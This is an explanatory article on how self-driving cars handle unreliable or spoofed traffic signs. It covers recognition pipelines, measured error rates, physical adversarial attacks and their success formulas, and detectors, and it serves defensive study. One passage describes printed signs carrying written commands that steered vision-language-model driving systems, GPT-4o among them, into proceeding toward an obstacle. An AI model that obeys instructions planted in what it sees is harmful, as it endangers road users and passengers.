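# Fallback route planning for autonomous vehicles when traffic signs are unreliable or spoofed

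## What traffic signs tell a self-driving car, and how that information fails

Fallback route planning means choosing a new route when a vehicle cannot continue on its planned one. An autonomous (self-driving) vehicle may need to do this when its software cannot rely on a traffic sign. A branch may hide the sign, a road crew may have forgotten to take it down, or someone may have put it up to deceive. Human drivers meet such signs too and can usually work out what to do from context. A self-driving vehicle needs software that detects when a sign may be unreliable and tries to resolve the doubt, a safe way to behave in the meantime, and another way to the destination if the doubt remains.

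Researchers and carmakers have worked on all of these steps, but mostly one at a time. No published system with measured results appears to go from a flagged sign to a new route. Carmakers began selling cars that could read speed-limit signs in 2008. In most cars the reading still goes to a driver, who can ignore it if it is obviously wrong, but in a driverless car it goes to other software.

### From the camera to the steering

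Take a car that approaches a junction where its route turns left, and suppose that a sign at the junction bans left turns.

The car first runs traffic-sign recognition software, which finds signs in camera images and assigns each a type, such as "stop" or "30 km/h". The camera usually sits behind the windshield near the mirror, according to Menon (2026), *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*. An ordinary car shows the result on a display. A self-driving car adds an entry to its software's picture of the road, recording the sign's type, such as "no left turn", and its location. Some designs keep that entry until the car has passed the sign's location, even if the camera loses sight of the sign. Engineers call this spatial memorization.

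Meanwhile, the car works out its own position, typically using satellite signals or cameras and a high-definition map, precisely enough to know which lane it is in. The map often includes traffic rules too, so it may already contain the turn ban or contradict it.

The behaviour planner, which chooses the next manoeuvre, now has to drop the left turn. The route planner, which chooses the sequence of roads to the destination, then has to find another route, perhaps straight on and then around the block. Control software turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration.

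In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe this general arrangement, in which perception and localization feed prediction, then planning, then control, while the overall route is set separately. They do not trace a turn ban through these modules, so the example above is an illustration, but their main point still applies. A wrong sensor reading does harm only if it persists through the later modules and changes how the vehicle moves.

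Those modules can remove an error or make it worse. If the software misreads a sign in a single camera frame, the error will probably disappear when it combines many frames. A misreading that recurs in most frames may persist, because tracking software bridges the gaps and makes an intermittent error steady. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar effect when an attacker injects a fake vehicle into the data from a lidar, a laser distance sensor. Faking an object less than five metres away is difficult on modern equipment, but faking a moving one further away is more practical. The prediction module may then extrapolate the fake vehicle's path into a collision course, so the car still brakes hard.

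Sign recognition is probably less well protected than obstacle detection. Radar or lidar can show that a vehicle detected by the camera isn't there, but a sign's meaning is mostly printed on its face, and cars rely on the camera to read it. The survey also leaves out cars that use one neural network to go from camera images straight to a driving path. These cars may have no explicit list of signs for a separate system to check.

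These modules work at different speeds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, puts steering and emergency braking on a time scale of milliseconds, and lane choice and overtaking on a time scale of seconds. It excludes the choice of destinations and waypoints from the "dynamic driving task" because it classes that choice as strategic. If the camera reads a turn ban three seconds before the junction, the car therefore has time to change its manoeuvre. Whether it also has time to switch to a good alternative route depends on which lane it is in and where that lane leads.

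### Speed and priority signs, and route signs

Stop, yield and speed-limit signs govern how a vehicle drives on a road. No-entry and one-way signs, turn bans, closures, detours and lane-assignment arrows govern which roads or lanes it may use. The behaviour planner can usually handle speed and priority signs alone, but signs that govern road or lane use also involve the route planner, because obeying them may prevent the vehicle from taking the planned road.

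A new route may not help when the software has detected a stop sign with little confidence. Treating the sign as genuine takes a few seconds, while the car stops, checks for cross traffic and continues along the same road. A detour might add minutes, and its roads have stop signs of their own, which the same camera has to read.

A doubtful no-entry sign is different because the car cannot partly obey it. If the sign is genuine and the car enters the street, it may meet oncoming traffic. The cautious choice is to stay out, which requires another route whether or not the sign is genuine.

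| Sign | What it governs | Obeying it in case of doubt | New route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, yield | Who goes first | Stop or give way, then continue | No |
| Speed limit | How fast to drive | Take the lower plausible speed, if traffic allows | No |
| No entry, one way | Whether the road is open in this direction | Stay out | Yes |
| Turn ban | Which exits a junction offers | Take a permitted exit | Usually |
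| Closure, detour | Whether the road is usable | Stay out, or follow the diversion | Yes |
| Lane assignment | Which lane leads where | Follow the lane | Sometimes |

The table is a rule of thumb with exceptions. Obeying a false 30 km/h limit on a motorway puts a slow car in front of fast traffic, and a new route doesn't help a car already on the motorway. Conversely, although a stop sign is a priority sign, an operator whose cars keep missing the one at a particular junction could reasonably route them around that junction. Rerouting is also more useful to a car that has time to plan ahead than to one already at the sign.

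### Four ways the information fails

The software can miss a sign. *What happens when AI gets confused*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of branches hanging in front of a stop sign. Unless the map also includes the stop sign, the car approaches the junction as if it had priority.

The software can also detect a sign but mistake it for a different one. Fraunhofer mentions graffiti on a speed-limit sign, and paint could make a 30 look like an 80. Missed signs and wrongly classified signs both count as misread, whether or not anyone intended the error.

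The software can also detect a rule that does not apply, for instance because a billboard shows a stop sign or a road crew's lorry is carrying one on the back. It recognises the shape, colour and lettering correctly but lacks the context that makes a driver ignore the sign.

Finally, a genuine sign can be out of date or contradict the map. A crew may finish its roadworks and leave the temporary speed limit sign standing, in which case the sign is wrong and the map may be right. Or a town may make a street one-way and put up the correct signs while the car's map still shows traffic in both directions. Software cannot tell whether the sign or the map is wrong from the disagreement alone. A better camera would not help, since the camera read both signs correctly.

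Sign recognition can fail without an attacker. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* warns owners about signs that are faded, bent, rotated, damaged, partly hidden by trees, or covered by mud, snow or frost. Stickers belong on the same list. Honda also lists tyre chains, a modified suspension, a trailer, and a heavy load in the boot, which tilts the car. Honda gives no figures for how often these conditions cause misreadings, so that would have to be measured.

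An attacker can cause the same failures on purpose. A spoofed sign is one that somebody has placed, altered or projected so that a vehicle reads a rule that does not apply. Researchers use the term "hiding attack" for tampering that makes a genuine sign go undetected, and "appearing attack" for tampering that makes the vehicle detect a sign that is not there. To the vehicle, a hiding attack can look much the same as an overgrown hedge covering a sign. An untrusted sign is a detected sign that the vehicle's own checks have marked as possibly false or misread, whatever the cause. A sign that the software missed entirely cannot be marked this way, so something else, such as the map, has to reveal that it was missed.

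### Who has to respond

SAE International, an association of engineers, and the standards body ISO share a vocabulary for automated driving, which iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* reproduces. The vocabulary defines six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. A level describes the feature in use rather than the whole car, so a car may offer Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park.

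At Levels 1 and 2, the software steers, controls speed, or does both while the driver constantly supervises, so the driver must notice a stop sign hidden behind branches. Under the international rules for driver assistance published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, such systems support the driver but do not replace them. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage from driving.

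At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, but a person has to be ready to take over. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* states, "You will need to drive if prompted in order to maintain safety". After the prompt, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. This handover works when the system detects a failure. If the software misreads a sign with full confidence, it sends no prompt, and the person, who was free to look away, has no particular reason to look up.

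At Levels 4 and 5, the system has to cope without anyone's help. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no duty to watch the road, and the car may have no driving controls.

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. A driverless taxi's domain might be one mapped city, day and night, but not in snow. The European Commission's definition also covers the presence or absence of particular road features, so a manufacturer could in principle make readable signs one of the domain's conditions.

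A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not continue the trip. The iTeh Standards text allows the vehicle to stop in its own lane, leave the traffic lanes before stopping, or drive itself back to its depot.

In the same text, fallback is the response to a system failure that affects the driving, or to leaving the operational design domain. A person takes over the driving or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, or the system brings it to that condition by itself. Engineers also use the word more loosely, for whatever the vehicle or a person does when the automated system cannot continue as planned. "Fallback route" uses this looser sense, since a car that takes a different street has neither stopped nor handed over control.

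A misread sign may not trigger a fallback under the strict definition, because the camera and computer still work and the car is on a road it was built for. The European Commission accordingly treats a false or missed detection as a shortcoming of the intended function, separate from hazards caused by malfunctions. The car keeps driving unless a check marks the sign as untrusted or a rule counts a road with untrusted signs as outside the operational design domain.

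The terminology may change again soon. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July of a draft regulation on automated driving systems, which will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. GlobalAutoRegs lists draft amendments from May that replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

### The responses available

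When a sign ahead is untrusted, a vehicle can continue cautiously on its route, leaving more room and preparing to brake. It can slow down, which also gives the camera more time to capture the sign. It can also stop, either briefly at the junction or to end the trip in a minimal risk condition. The right choice depends on the distance, the traffic and the kind of sign.

A self-driving car can also request help from a person. If there is a driver on board, it can alert the driver. A driverless car can use remote assistance, in which remote staff respond to its queries or suggest a path without driving it. The European Commission's rules allow a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still. After an emergency stop, the operator may also ask the system to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The operator must not drive the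 vehicle.

The vehicle can also reroute. The Commission's open-ended list of ways a system may respond to difficult conditions includes lower speeds, stopping manoeuvres, collision avoidance and remote intervention, but not a new route. Under the same rules, an operator on board or at a distance may change the itinerary. In the SAE and ISO vocabulary, choosing the route of a driverless trip can be part of fleet operations, the work of the company that runs the cars. So the decision to take another road may fall to the car's own route planner, a remote operator or the company's dispatchers, and the last two may not have seen the sign.

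## How often signs are misread or successfully faked

Slowing down, stopping or taking another road because of a doubtful sign delays the trip and can itself be dangerous, so how readily a car should do so depends on how often signs mislead it. Ordinary errors are common, at least for speed limits. Attacks that hide a genuine sign have mostly failed against cars on sale, but attacks that fake a sign have succeeded much more often in the few tests so far.

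### Errors with nobody interfering

The best field figures come from intelligent speed assistance, which the EU has required in every new car since 2024. It uses a camera, GPS data or both to show the driver the current speed limit and give an alert when it changes. According to Auto Express' *Speed limit warning fail*, a system passes the EU's test if it has the right limit for at least 90% of the distance over 250 miles of varied roads and displays a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign.

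Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles. Each time the speed limit changed, the team also recorded whether the car showed the correct new limit.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

All three cars meet the EU's 90% threshold, yet the MG was wrong at about one in four speed limit changes. The threshold is measured by distance, so short errors barely affect it. If a car misses one of five limit changes on a 20-mile drive, and the missed limit covers half a mile through a village, where the limit matters most, the car is still right for 97.5% of the distance but at only 80% of the changes.

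The rate at limit changes is more useful for a self-driving car, because the car has to act on a sign when it reaches it. But some of the errors probably came from the map rather than the camera. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and with LED speed signs. Three cars are also a small sample, and the test covered only speed limits, so it doesn't show how often a car misses a stop sign or a no-entry sign. Waymo's trouble with road closures in 2026, which a later section covers, is more relevant to that.

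FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* reports that cars in the same tests displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, none of which legally exists on UK roads. If adaptive cruise control follows a false limit, the car can brake or accelerate unexpectedly. Al-Ani wants carmakers to filter out nonexistent limits, which should be easy. The filter would not catch a 30 misread as a 50, however, since both are legal limits.

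A car can also recognise a sign correctly and still apply the wrong limit. *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports on a test by Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. The group tested Tesla's supervised driving system over about 400 km in July 2026. The car's screen showed that it had recognised the 30 km/h signs, but it often displayed a limit of 50 km/h. The car broke the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. This was a small test by an advocacy group, and Tesla published a study in September saying that its cars do not speed excessively. If the group's account is right, the error arose after the car had recognised the signs, so better sign recognition would not have prevented it.

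### Hiding signs from cars on sale

Security researchers have been tricking sign-recognition software since at least 2017, mostly with printed patterns on stickers or posters. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six works from 2017 to 2024 that hid or faked signs this way in the physical world. Four tested only academic software, and the other two each tested a single model of car.

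Wang and colleagues therefore borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, attacked all four, and presented the results at NDSS 2025, a computer security conference. To protect the manufacturers, they list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which four they tested.

An attacker normally cannot inspect the software of a car on sale. The practical approach is to design the pattern against a publicly available model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the car. The team took the three published hiding attacks that had carried over best to unfamiliar software in physical tests. Their inventors had reported success rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%. The team reproduced each attack with two surrogates, which made six patterns for each type of sign.

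Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, with one car doing both. The team tested six attack patterns against each of these five functions and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. The tests took place on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph. An attack counted as successful if the car's display failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed-limit sign as the car passed it. Every car displayed the unaltered signs correctly every time.

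| Car and function | Patterns that hid the sign | Remembers a sign once seen? |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two worked in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. The often-repeated finding of 100% success applies only to those two patterns and to the stop-sign function of one car. No attack worked on the same car's speed-limit function. The attack with the earlier 89.8% success rate, whose inventors had also reported fooling a production car, failed against all four.

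These numbers are much better than earlier evidence, but they are still limited. A pattern that works one time in five would fail all three runs about half the time, so a zero in the table doesn't mean that the attack never works. The low speed probably helped the cars too. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but about 4 seconds at 30 mph, so on a real road the camera has far less time to detect the sign. The team estimates that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, although the team tested one model from each of four, so I would not treat a third as a minimum.

 

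The study also leaves out attacks that turn one sign into another. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a small test of such an attack, using a 35 mph sign with two printed bars stuck over about 19% of its surface. The sign was photographed from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Together, four ordinary classifiers identified it correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained to resist tampering did so in 12 of 16. These were single photographs, whereas a car sees the sign many times as it approaches.

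### What a car's memory does to the odds

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues tested whether the cars used spatial memorization, which keeps a sign in memory after it is out of view. They held a sign in front of a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving on. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds in every run, but Car 1 never did. Ordinary object tracking typically retains an object for less than three seconds.

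If a car stores each sign it detects, an attack that hides a real sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. An attack that makes a fake sign appear has to work only once, because the car then stores the fake.

Suppose a car has *n* independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack works at each with probability *p*. A hiding attack must work every time, so it succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An appearing attack needs to work only once, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 chances, a hiding pattern that works 90% of the time at each succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, while an appearing pattern that works only 10% of the time at each succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

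| Success at each chance | Chances | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | under 0.01% | 41% |
| 10% | 20 | under 0.01% | 88% |
| 50% | 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 5 | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 20 | 12% | over 99.9% |

The independence assumption is probably wrong for a real approach. Two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart look nearly the same, so a pattern that works on one will usually work on the next. If the images were perfectly correlated, memory would make no difference, and the 90% hiding pattern would succeed 90% of the time. The actual success rate is somewhere between 12% and 90%, and these figures are not enough to determine where.

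Wang and colleagues use a more careful version of the same formulas. They divide the approach into *k* distance bands and measure the attack's success rate in each, *f*₁ to *f*ₖ. They then work out how many chances the car has to memorize the sign. If the software can detect an untouched sign from distance *d*, the car drives at speed *v*, and a memory takes time *t* to form, the number of chances is *m* = *d*/(*vt*). Their two measures are:

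- Hiding: SysHA = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)^(*m*/*k*)
- Appearing: SysAA = 1 − [(1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₖ)]^(*m*/*k*)

When the success rate is the same in every band, these formulas reduce to the simple ones with *m* in place of *n*. They still assume independence, but they allow an attack's success rate to vary with distance. This matters because one of the three hiding attacks worked 88.9% of the time within 5 metres but only 3.1% of the time between 15 and 20 metres. A car that remembers signs would probably have detected the sign at the longer distance.

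The number of chances also matters, and nobody outside the carmakers knows it. The shortest display in the memory test was one second, so a memory forms in a second or less. Wang and colleagues calculate two to five chances, assuming that a memory takes a full second to form and the sign is visible for two to five seconds. The 20 chances in the example above would require a memory to form in about a ninth of a second, for a car travelling at 30 mph that detects the sign from 30 metres.

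The team recalculated success rates for the three hiding attacks with the new measure, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memory times from 0.05 to 1 second. Even when the attacker had full access to the software, average success fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for one attack, from 87.1% to 45.1% for another and from 47.5% to 5.2% for the third. Against six models the attacker had not seen, the average across the three attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. One method that can both hide and fake signs had success rates, by the new measure, of 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking against unseen models.

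The table of results above doesn't fit very well with Wang and colleagues' suggestion that memory may be a major factor in why the attacks failed on the car park roof. Car 1 had no memory for signs but resisted every attack, and the only function that any attack fooled, the stop-sign function of Car 2, was in a car that did have one. The patterns may not have suited the software in most of the cars. Wang and colleagues say they cannot explain why Car 2's stop-sign function was so vulnerable, since they have no access to the software.

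### Faking signs

If the arithmetic is roughly right, appearing attacks should work better against real cars, and the one detailed test available suggests they do. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or advertising but that software recognises as traffic signs (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). Two members of the team also worked on the car park study.

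Researchers drove two production cars from leading brands past the pictures, ten times for each arrangement, and moved the car away after each run to clear its memory. One picture made the car display a 5 km/h speed limit, and another a "children crossing" warning. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs.

The success rate is striking, but the test was narrow. It used two cars and two types of sign on one sunny afternoon. An attack counted as a success if a symbol appeared on a display, and nobody measured whether a car braked. In outdoor tests against academic software, the fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of cases in sunshine and 47.8% at night. The disguise is also imperfect. Of 121 survey respondents, 21% thought they were looking at a real sign, and only 41% thought such an image was likely to turn up in daily life.

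An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, but early enough for the car to act on it. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while older fakes never did. Their fake fooled the software from 30 metres. The older fake they examined most closely worked only from about 15 metres, which left too little time to affect the car's driving.

### Newer attacks and their limits

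Patches that look natural to people have had weaker results when the aim is to hide a sign. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) stuck pictures derived from a peacock, a dog and a bear on a stop sign in front of a small robot car. At 0.30 metres, the large patches cut the software's confidence in the sign by up to 0.36, from 0.78. At 0.90 metres, the animal patches changed it by at most 0.02. Plain white or black squares sometimes did as well or better, which suggests part of the effect came simply from covering the sign.

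These tests used a stationary car and sign and measured confidence, so it isn't clear how often the car would have missed the sign altogether. The pattern over distance still matters, because a patch that works only at close range is of little use against a car that detected the sign from further away and kept it in memory.

Other attacks use light. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) displayed changing patterns in near-infrared light, which people cannot see, and report high success rates against 12 sign classifiers at distances of up to 20 metres. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras, describes an experiment in which sunlight from a mirror made software read a 30 km/h sign as 80. It also describes patches that take effect only when headlights shine on them at night,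 so a road crew inspecting the sign by day might find nothing wrong. These demonstrations show what is possible, but they cannot be used as an error rate because researchers tend to publish the attacks that work.

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Because these systems can read, they are vulnerable to written commands in a way that ordinary sign recognition is not. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a printed sign with such a command could influence one. Their main driving test used DriveLM, a research system that asks the model a series of questions about six camera images and then picks an action such as braking or turning.

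With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the sign produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of cases. On images not used to design the signs, the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% when no sign was in view. InternVL, a smaller open model, chose the attacker's action 51.3% of the time with the sign and 33.1% of the time without it, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

The team then tested printed signs on a small robot car with another robot blocking its path. GPT-4o commanded the car to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the other robot and 92.5% with the sign beside that robot. In one example, the model's written reasoning mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as a reason to proceed.

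The tests involved no production cars, and those on DriveLM used still images. The attackers could query the model as often as they needed and knew its instructions. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may resist better. But the finding matters for any car that relies on such a model, because software that looks for suspicious stop signs and speed limits is unlikely to flag a written command. Similar tricks can also change a car's route, as a later section explains.

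### How often anyone tries

Researchers staged all of these attacks, so the success rates apply only once a false or altered sign is in place. We cannot tell from them how often people place such signs on public roads, or whether anyone has done so maliciously. Police reports and manufacturers' incident records would be the places to look for that information.

If attackers tampered with one speed-limit sign in every 10,000 and always succeeded, a car as accurate as the BMW in Thatcham's test would get about 970 of those 10,000 limits wrong for ordinary reasons and one because of an attacker. The tampering rate is made up for this rough comparison and is probably far too high. Nearly all the problems found by software that flags doubtful signs would come from dirt, LED displays and outdated maps.

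Attacks still matter because an attacker can choose a dangerous place, such as a stop sign at a blind junction. Ordinary errors happen wherever the camera or the map is poor, and a wrong speed limit on a quiet road usually harms nobody. An attacker can also reuse a pattern that works, since cars of the same model generally run the same software, and the two patterns that fooled Car 2 did so in every run.

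## Spotting a suspicious sign from the camera images

A car can check a sign with its own sensors before it consults a map or another vehicle. The checks range from a score on one image to comparisons over half a second of driving. Each check produces a number, and the car marks the sign as untrusted if it crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more bad signs but also flags more good ones, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of genuine, correctly read signs that the detector flags.

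Researchers have developed many such detectors but tested most of them on vehicles, pedestrians or everyday photographs. Only a few results concern road signs.

### Scoring a single image

Sign recognition often uses two neural networks. The first finds the sign and crops it out of the camera image, and the second classifies the crop. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, explain that this design handles hundreds of sign types better than a single network does. The classifier gives each type a score, for instance 0.65 for "stop", 0.2 for "yield" and 0.1 for "25 mph".

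In the simplest check, the car flags the sign if the classifier's top score is too low or too close to the second-highest. This takes almost no time because the classifier has already calculated the scores.

A more thorough check measures how unusual the image is for the type that the classifier chose. The network reduces each crop to a list of numbers, *x*. From the training images of that type, engineers calculate the average list *μ* and a matrix *Σ* that describes how the numbers usually vary. The distance is then

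*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

If the threshold is set so that 99% of genuine signs in a test set fall below it, the false alarm rate is 1% only for signs that resemble the test set. Mud, rust and low sun increase the distance, so the rate will be higher where they are more common than in the test set.

These scores don't reliably distinguish tampering from ordinary obstruction. In the robot-car tests by D'Urso and colleagues, plain squares sometimes lowered the software's confidence as much as the designed patches did. An attacker can also design a pattern that scores high for the wrong sign type, which won't trigger a low-confidence alarm.

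A high detection rate may also apply to a different problem. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that a small network identified tampered sign images more than 99% of the time, but these were images that an attacker had slipped into the training data. Such a network can help a company clean its data before training, but the result does not show that a car could spot a doctored sign at the roadside.

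### Searching for a patch, and what a certificate guarantees

Many attacks alter only part of a sign, so a detector can search for the altered part. Some detectors look for unusual patterns in the image, but an attacker who knows which patterns they flag can often avoid producing them. Certified defences try to solve this problem with a mathematical proof.

PatchCleanser, which Sato and colleagues treat as the state of the art for image classifiers, assumes the attacker controls one patch of at most a known size, anywhere in the image. It covers part of the image with a blank mask, classifies the rest, and moves the mask until it has covered every place the patch could be. At least one mask position must hide the whole patch. PatchCleanser also tries masks in pairs.

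Suppose the classifier gives the correct label *y* for the untouched image under every pair of masks. An attacker then adds a patch, and mask *m* covers it. With *m* in place, the attacked image is identical to the masked original, so the classifier still returns *y* wherever the second mask goes. If a different first mask leads to a wrong label, adding *m* as the second mask changes the label back to *y*. Only *y* therefore stays the same under every second mask, so the software outputs *y*. This holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

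The guarantee does not cover a patch larger than the assumed size, several patches when the proof allows for one, or light that falls across the whole sign. It also depends on the classifier reading the sign correctly with two pieces missing. That may be reasonable to expect with a photograph of a dog, but a 35 mph sign can look like an 85 mph sign if something alters the left side of the 3.

*Invisible Reflections* tests this weakness with simulated infrared laser spots on stop and speed-limit signs. It averages the results over classifiers trained on three sets of sign images, with masks sized for patches covering 2% or 4% of the image.

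| Assumed patch size | Images | Accuracy without PatchCleanser | Accuracy with it | Wrong label certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Genuine | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| 2% | Attacked | 29% | 4% | 54% |
| 4% | Genuine | 95% | 66% | 29% |
| 4% | Attacked | 29% | 4% | 71% |

The paper's headline figure, that PatchCleanser mis-certified more than 33.5% of cases, is the average of the 13% and 54% in the first two rows, so it mixes genuine and attacked signs. The 2% test was also somewhat unfair to the method, because it assumed a patch 9 pixels wide and the laser spots were about 10, so the proof did not apply to the attacks. The 4% setting did allow for spots of that size, but its larger masks hid more of the sign, and mis-certification rose to an average of 50%.

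In one example at the 4% setting, all 36 combinations of masks made the classifier read a stop sign as "yield". Because the answers agreed, PatchCleanser certified the wrong label. The proof shows that a patch cannot change the answer, but the masks themselves can make the answer wrong. The method certified the correct label for only 16% of genuine signs at the 2% setting and for none at the 4% setting.

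Masking also takes time because every combination needs its own pass through the classifier. Assuming 2 milliseconds per pass, 36 sequential passes would take 72 milliseconds for one sign in one frame.

### Comparing several readings

Wang and colleagues found in car park tests that a pattern designed to fool one network may not fool another. A car could therefore run two different classifiers and flag any sign on which they disagree.

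The infrared laser study gives some idea of how well a second classifier would expose a spoofed sign. Sato and colleagues designed attacks against a simple network and tried them on three other designs, using two sets of training images, which gave six pairings. The stop-sign attack worked in only one pairing and failed completely in the other five, where a second classifier would have exposed it. The speed-limit attack worked every time in all six. Two networks would disagree in that case only if they misread the sign in different ways, and Sato and colleagues do not report whether they did. They attribute the difference between the two attacks to contrast, because the laser's false colour stands out more on a white sign than on a red one.

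A version that needs less computation compares one network's readings of the original image and an altered copy. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) describes an attack detector that reduces the number of colour levels in each frame, runs the object detector on both versions and measures how far the outputs differ. It counts a difference as an attack only if it lasts longer than the tracking software keeps an object it can no longer detect, since a shorter disturbance would not affect the car's driving. The tests used driving videos with tampered frames inserted. Reducing the colour levels can remove faint digital noise, but it probably has much less effect on a large, bold sticker.

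Cars with several cameras can also compare their views. *AD²* (2026) proposes a learned detector for cars whose software plans a path directly from camera images. It checks whether the left, centre and right cameras agree where their views overlap, and whether successive images are consistent. However, comparing cameras mainly reveals interference with one of them, because an alteration to the sign itself appears in every camera's images. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), an infrared attack on signs succeeded more than 90% of the time at almost all camera positions tested, which covered sideways distances of up to 2 metres.

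### Comparing successive frames

A car sees a sign many times as it approaches, so it can combine many weak checks into a stronger one. Suppose a detector classifies a single frame correctly 80% of the time. If errors in different frames were independent, a majority vote over nine frames would be right 98% of the time. If the detector were right only 40% of the time, as it might be against an unfamiliar attack, the same vote would be right only 27% of the time.

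A detector's errors across video frames are not independent, for the same reason that an attack's successes are not. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) therefore uses real videos of clean and tampered stop, yield and 35 mph signs. The camera starts about 15 metres away and moves closer over about 12 seconds, and the detector labels each frame using the frames before it. These are among the few test videos made for signs, but the camera moves much more slowly than a car at 30 mph, which would cover 15 metres in just over a second.

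A sudden change between frames can also make a sign suspicious. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a car that recognises a stop sign for three frames and starts to slow down. In the fourth frame, the attacker changes the label to a speed limit. Conventional software would stop braking, but a language model with access to seven frames identifies the inconsistency. An attack that works only at close range could cause such a switch, in which case the car would have good reason to trust the earlier reading.

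*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) applies the idea to the whole image. Its defense, ADAV, compares the object detector's raw output on the current frame with its output on a clean frame from half a second earlier. The squared difference averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) between two clean frames and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when a patch had entered the view.

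Those figures allow a rough estimate of the trade-off, assuming both sets of differences are normally distributed. A threshold of 36 would catch 99% of patches and raise a false alarm on 4.5% of clean comparisons. At two comparisons per second, that would be about five false alarms a minute. Raising the threshold to 44.7 would reduce that to about one every eight minutes, but the detector would then miss about a third of the patches. ADAV uses this comparison only as a first stage, so a false alarm requires some extra processing but need not affect the driving.

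Another approach, PercepGuard, tracks how the box around an object moves and changes size, and raises an alarm if this does not suit the object's class (Man, Muller and colleagues, *That Person Moves Like A Car*, 2023). It detected 96% of attacks on average in real-world tests with displayed and projected patches. According to *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on systems that follow a moving target by camera, PercepGuard originally had a 99.0% detection rate and a 5.0% false alarm rate, using the last ten frames.

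Checking an object's movement works well for catching a pedestrian misread as a car, because people and cars move differently. But a stop sign and a speed-limit sign both stand still, and their bounding boxes in the image grow in the same way as the vehicle approaches, so movement cannot distinguish one kind of sign from another. It can still show that an object is not a fixed sign.

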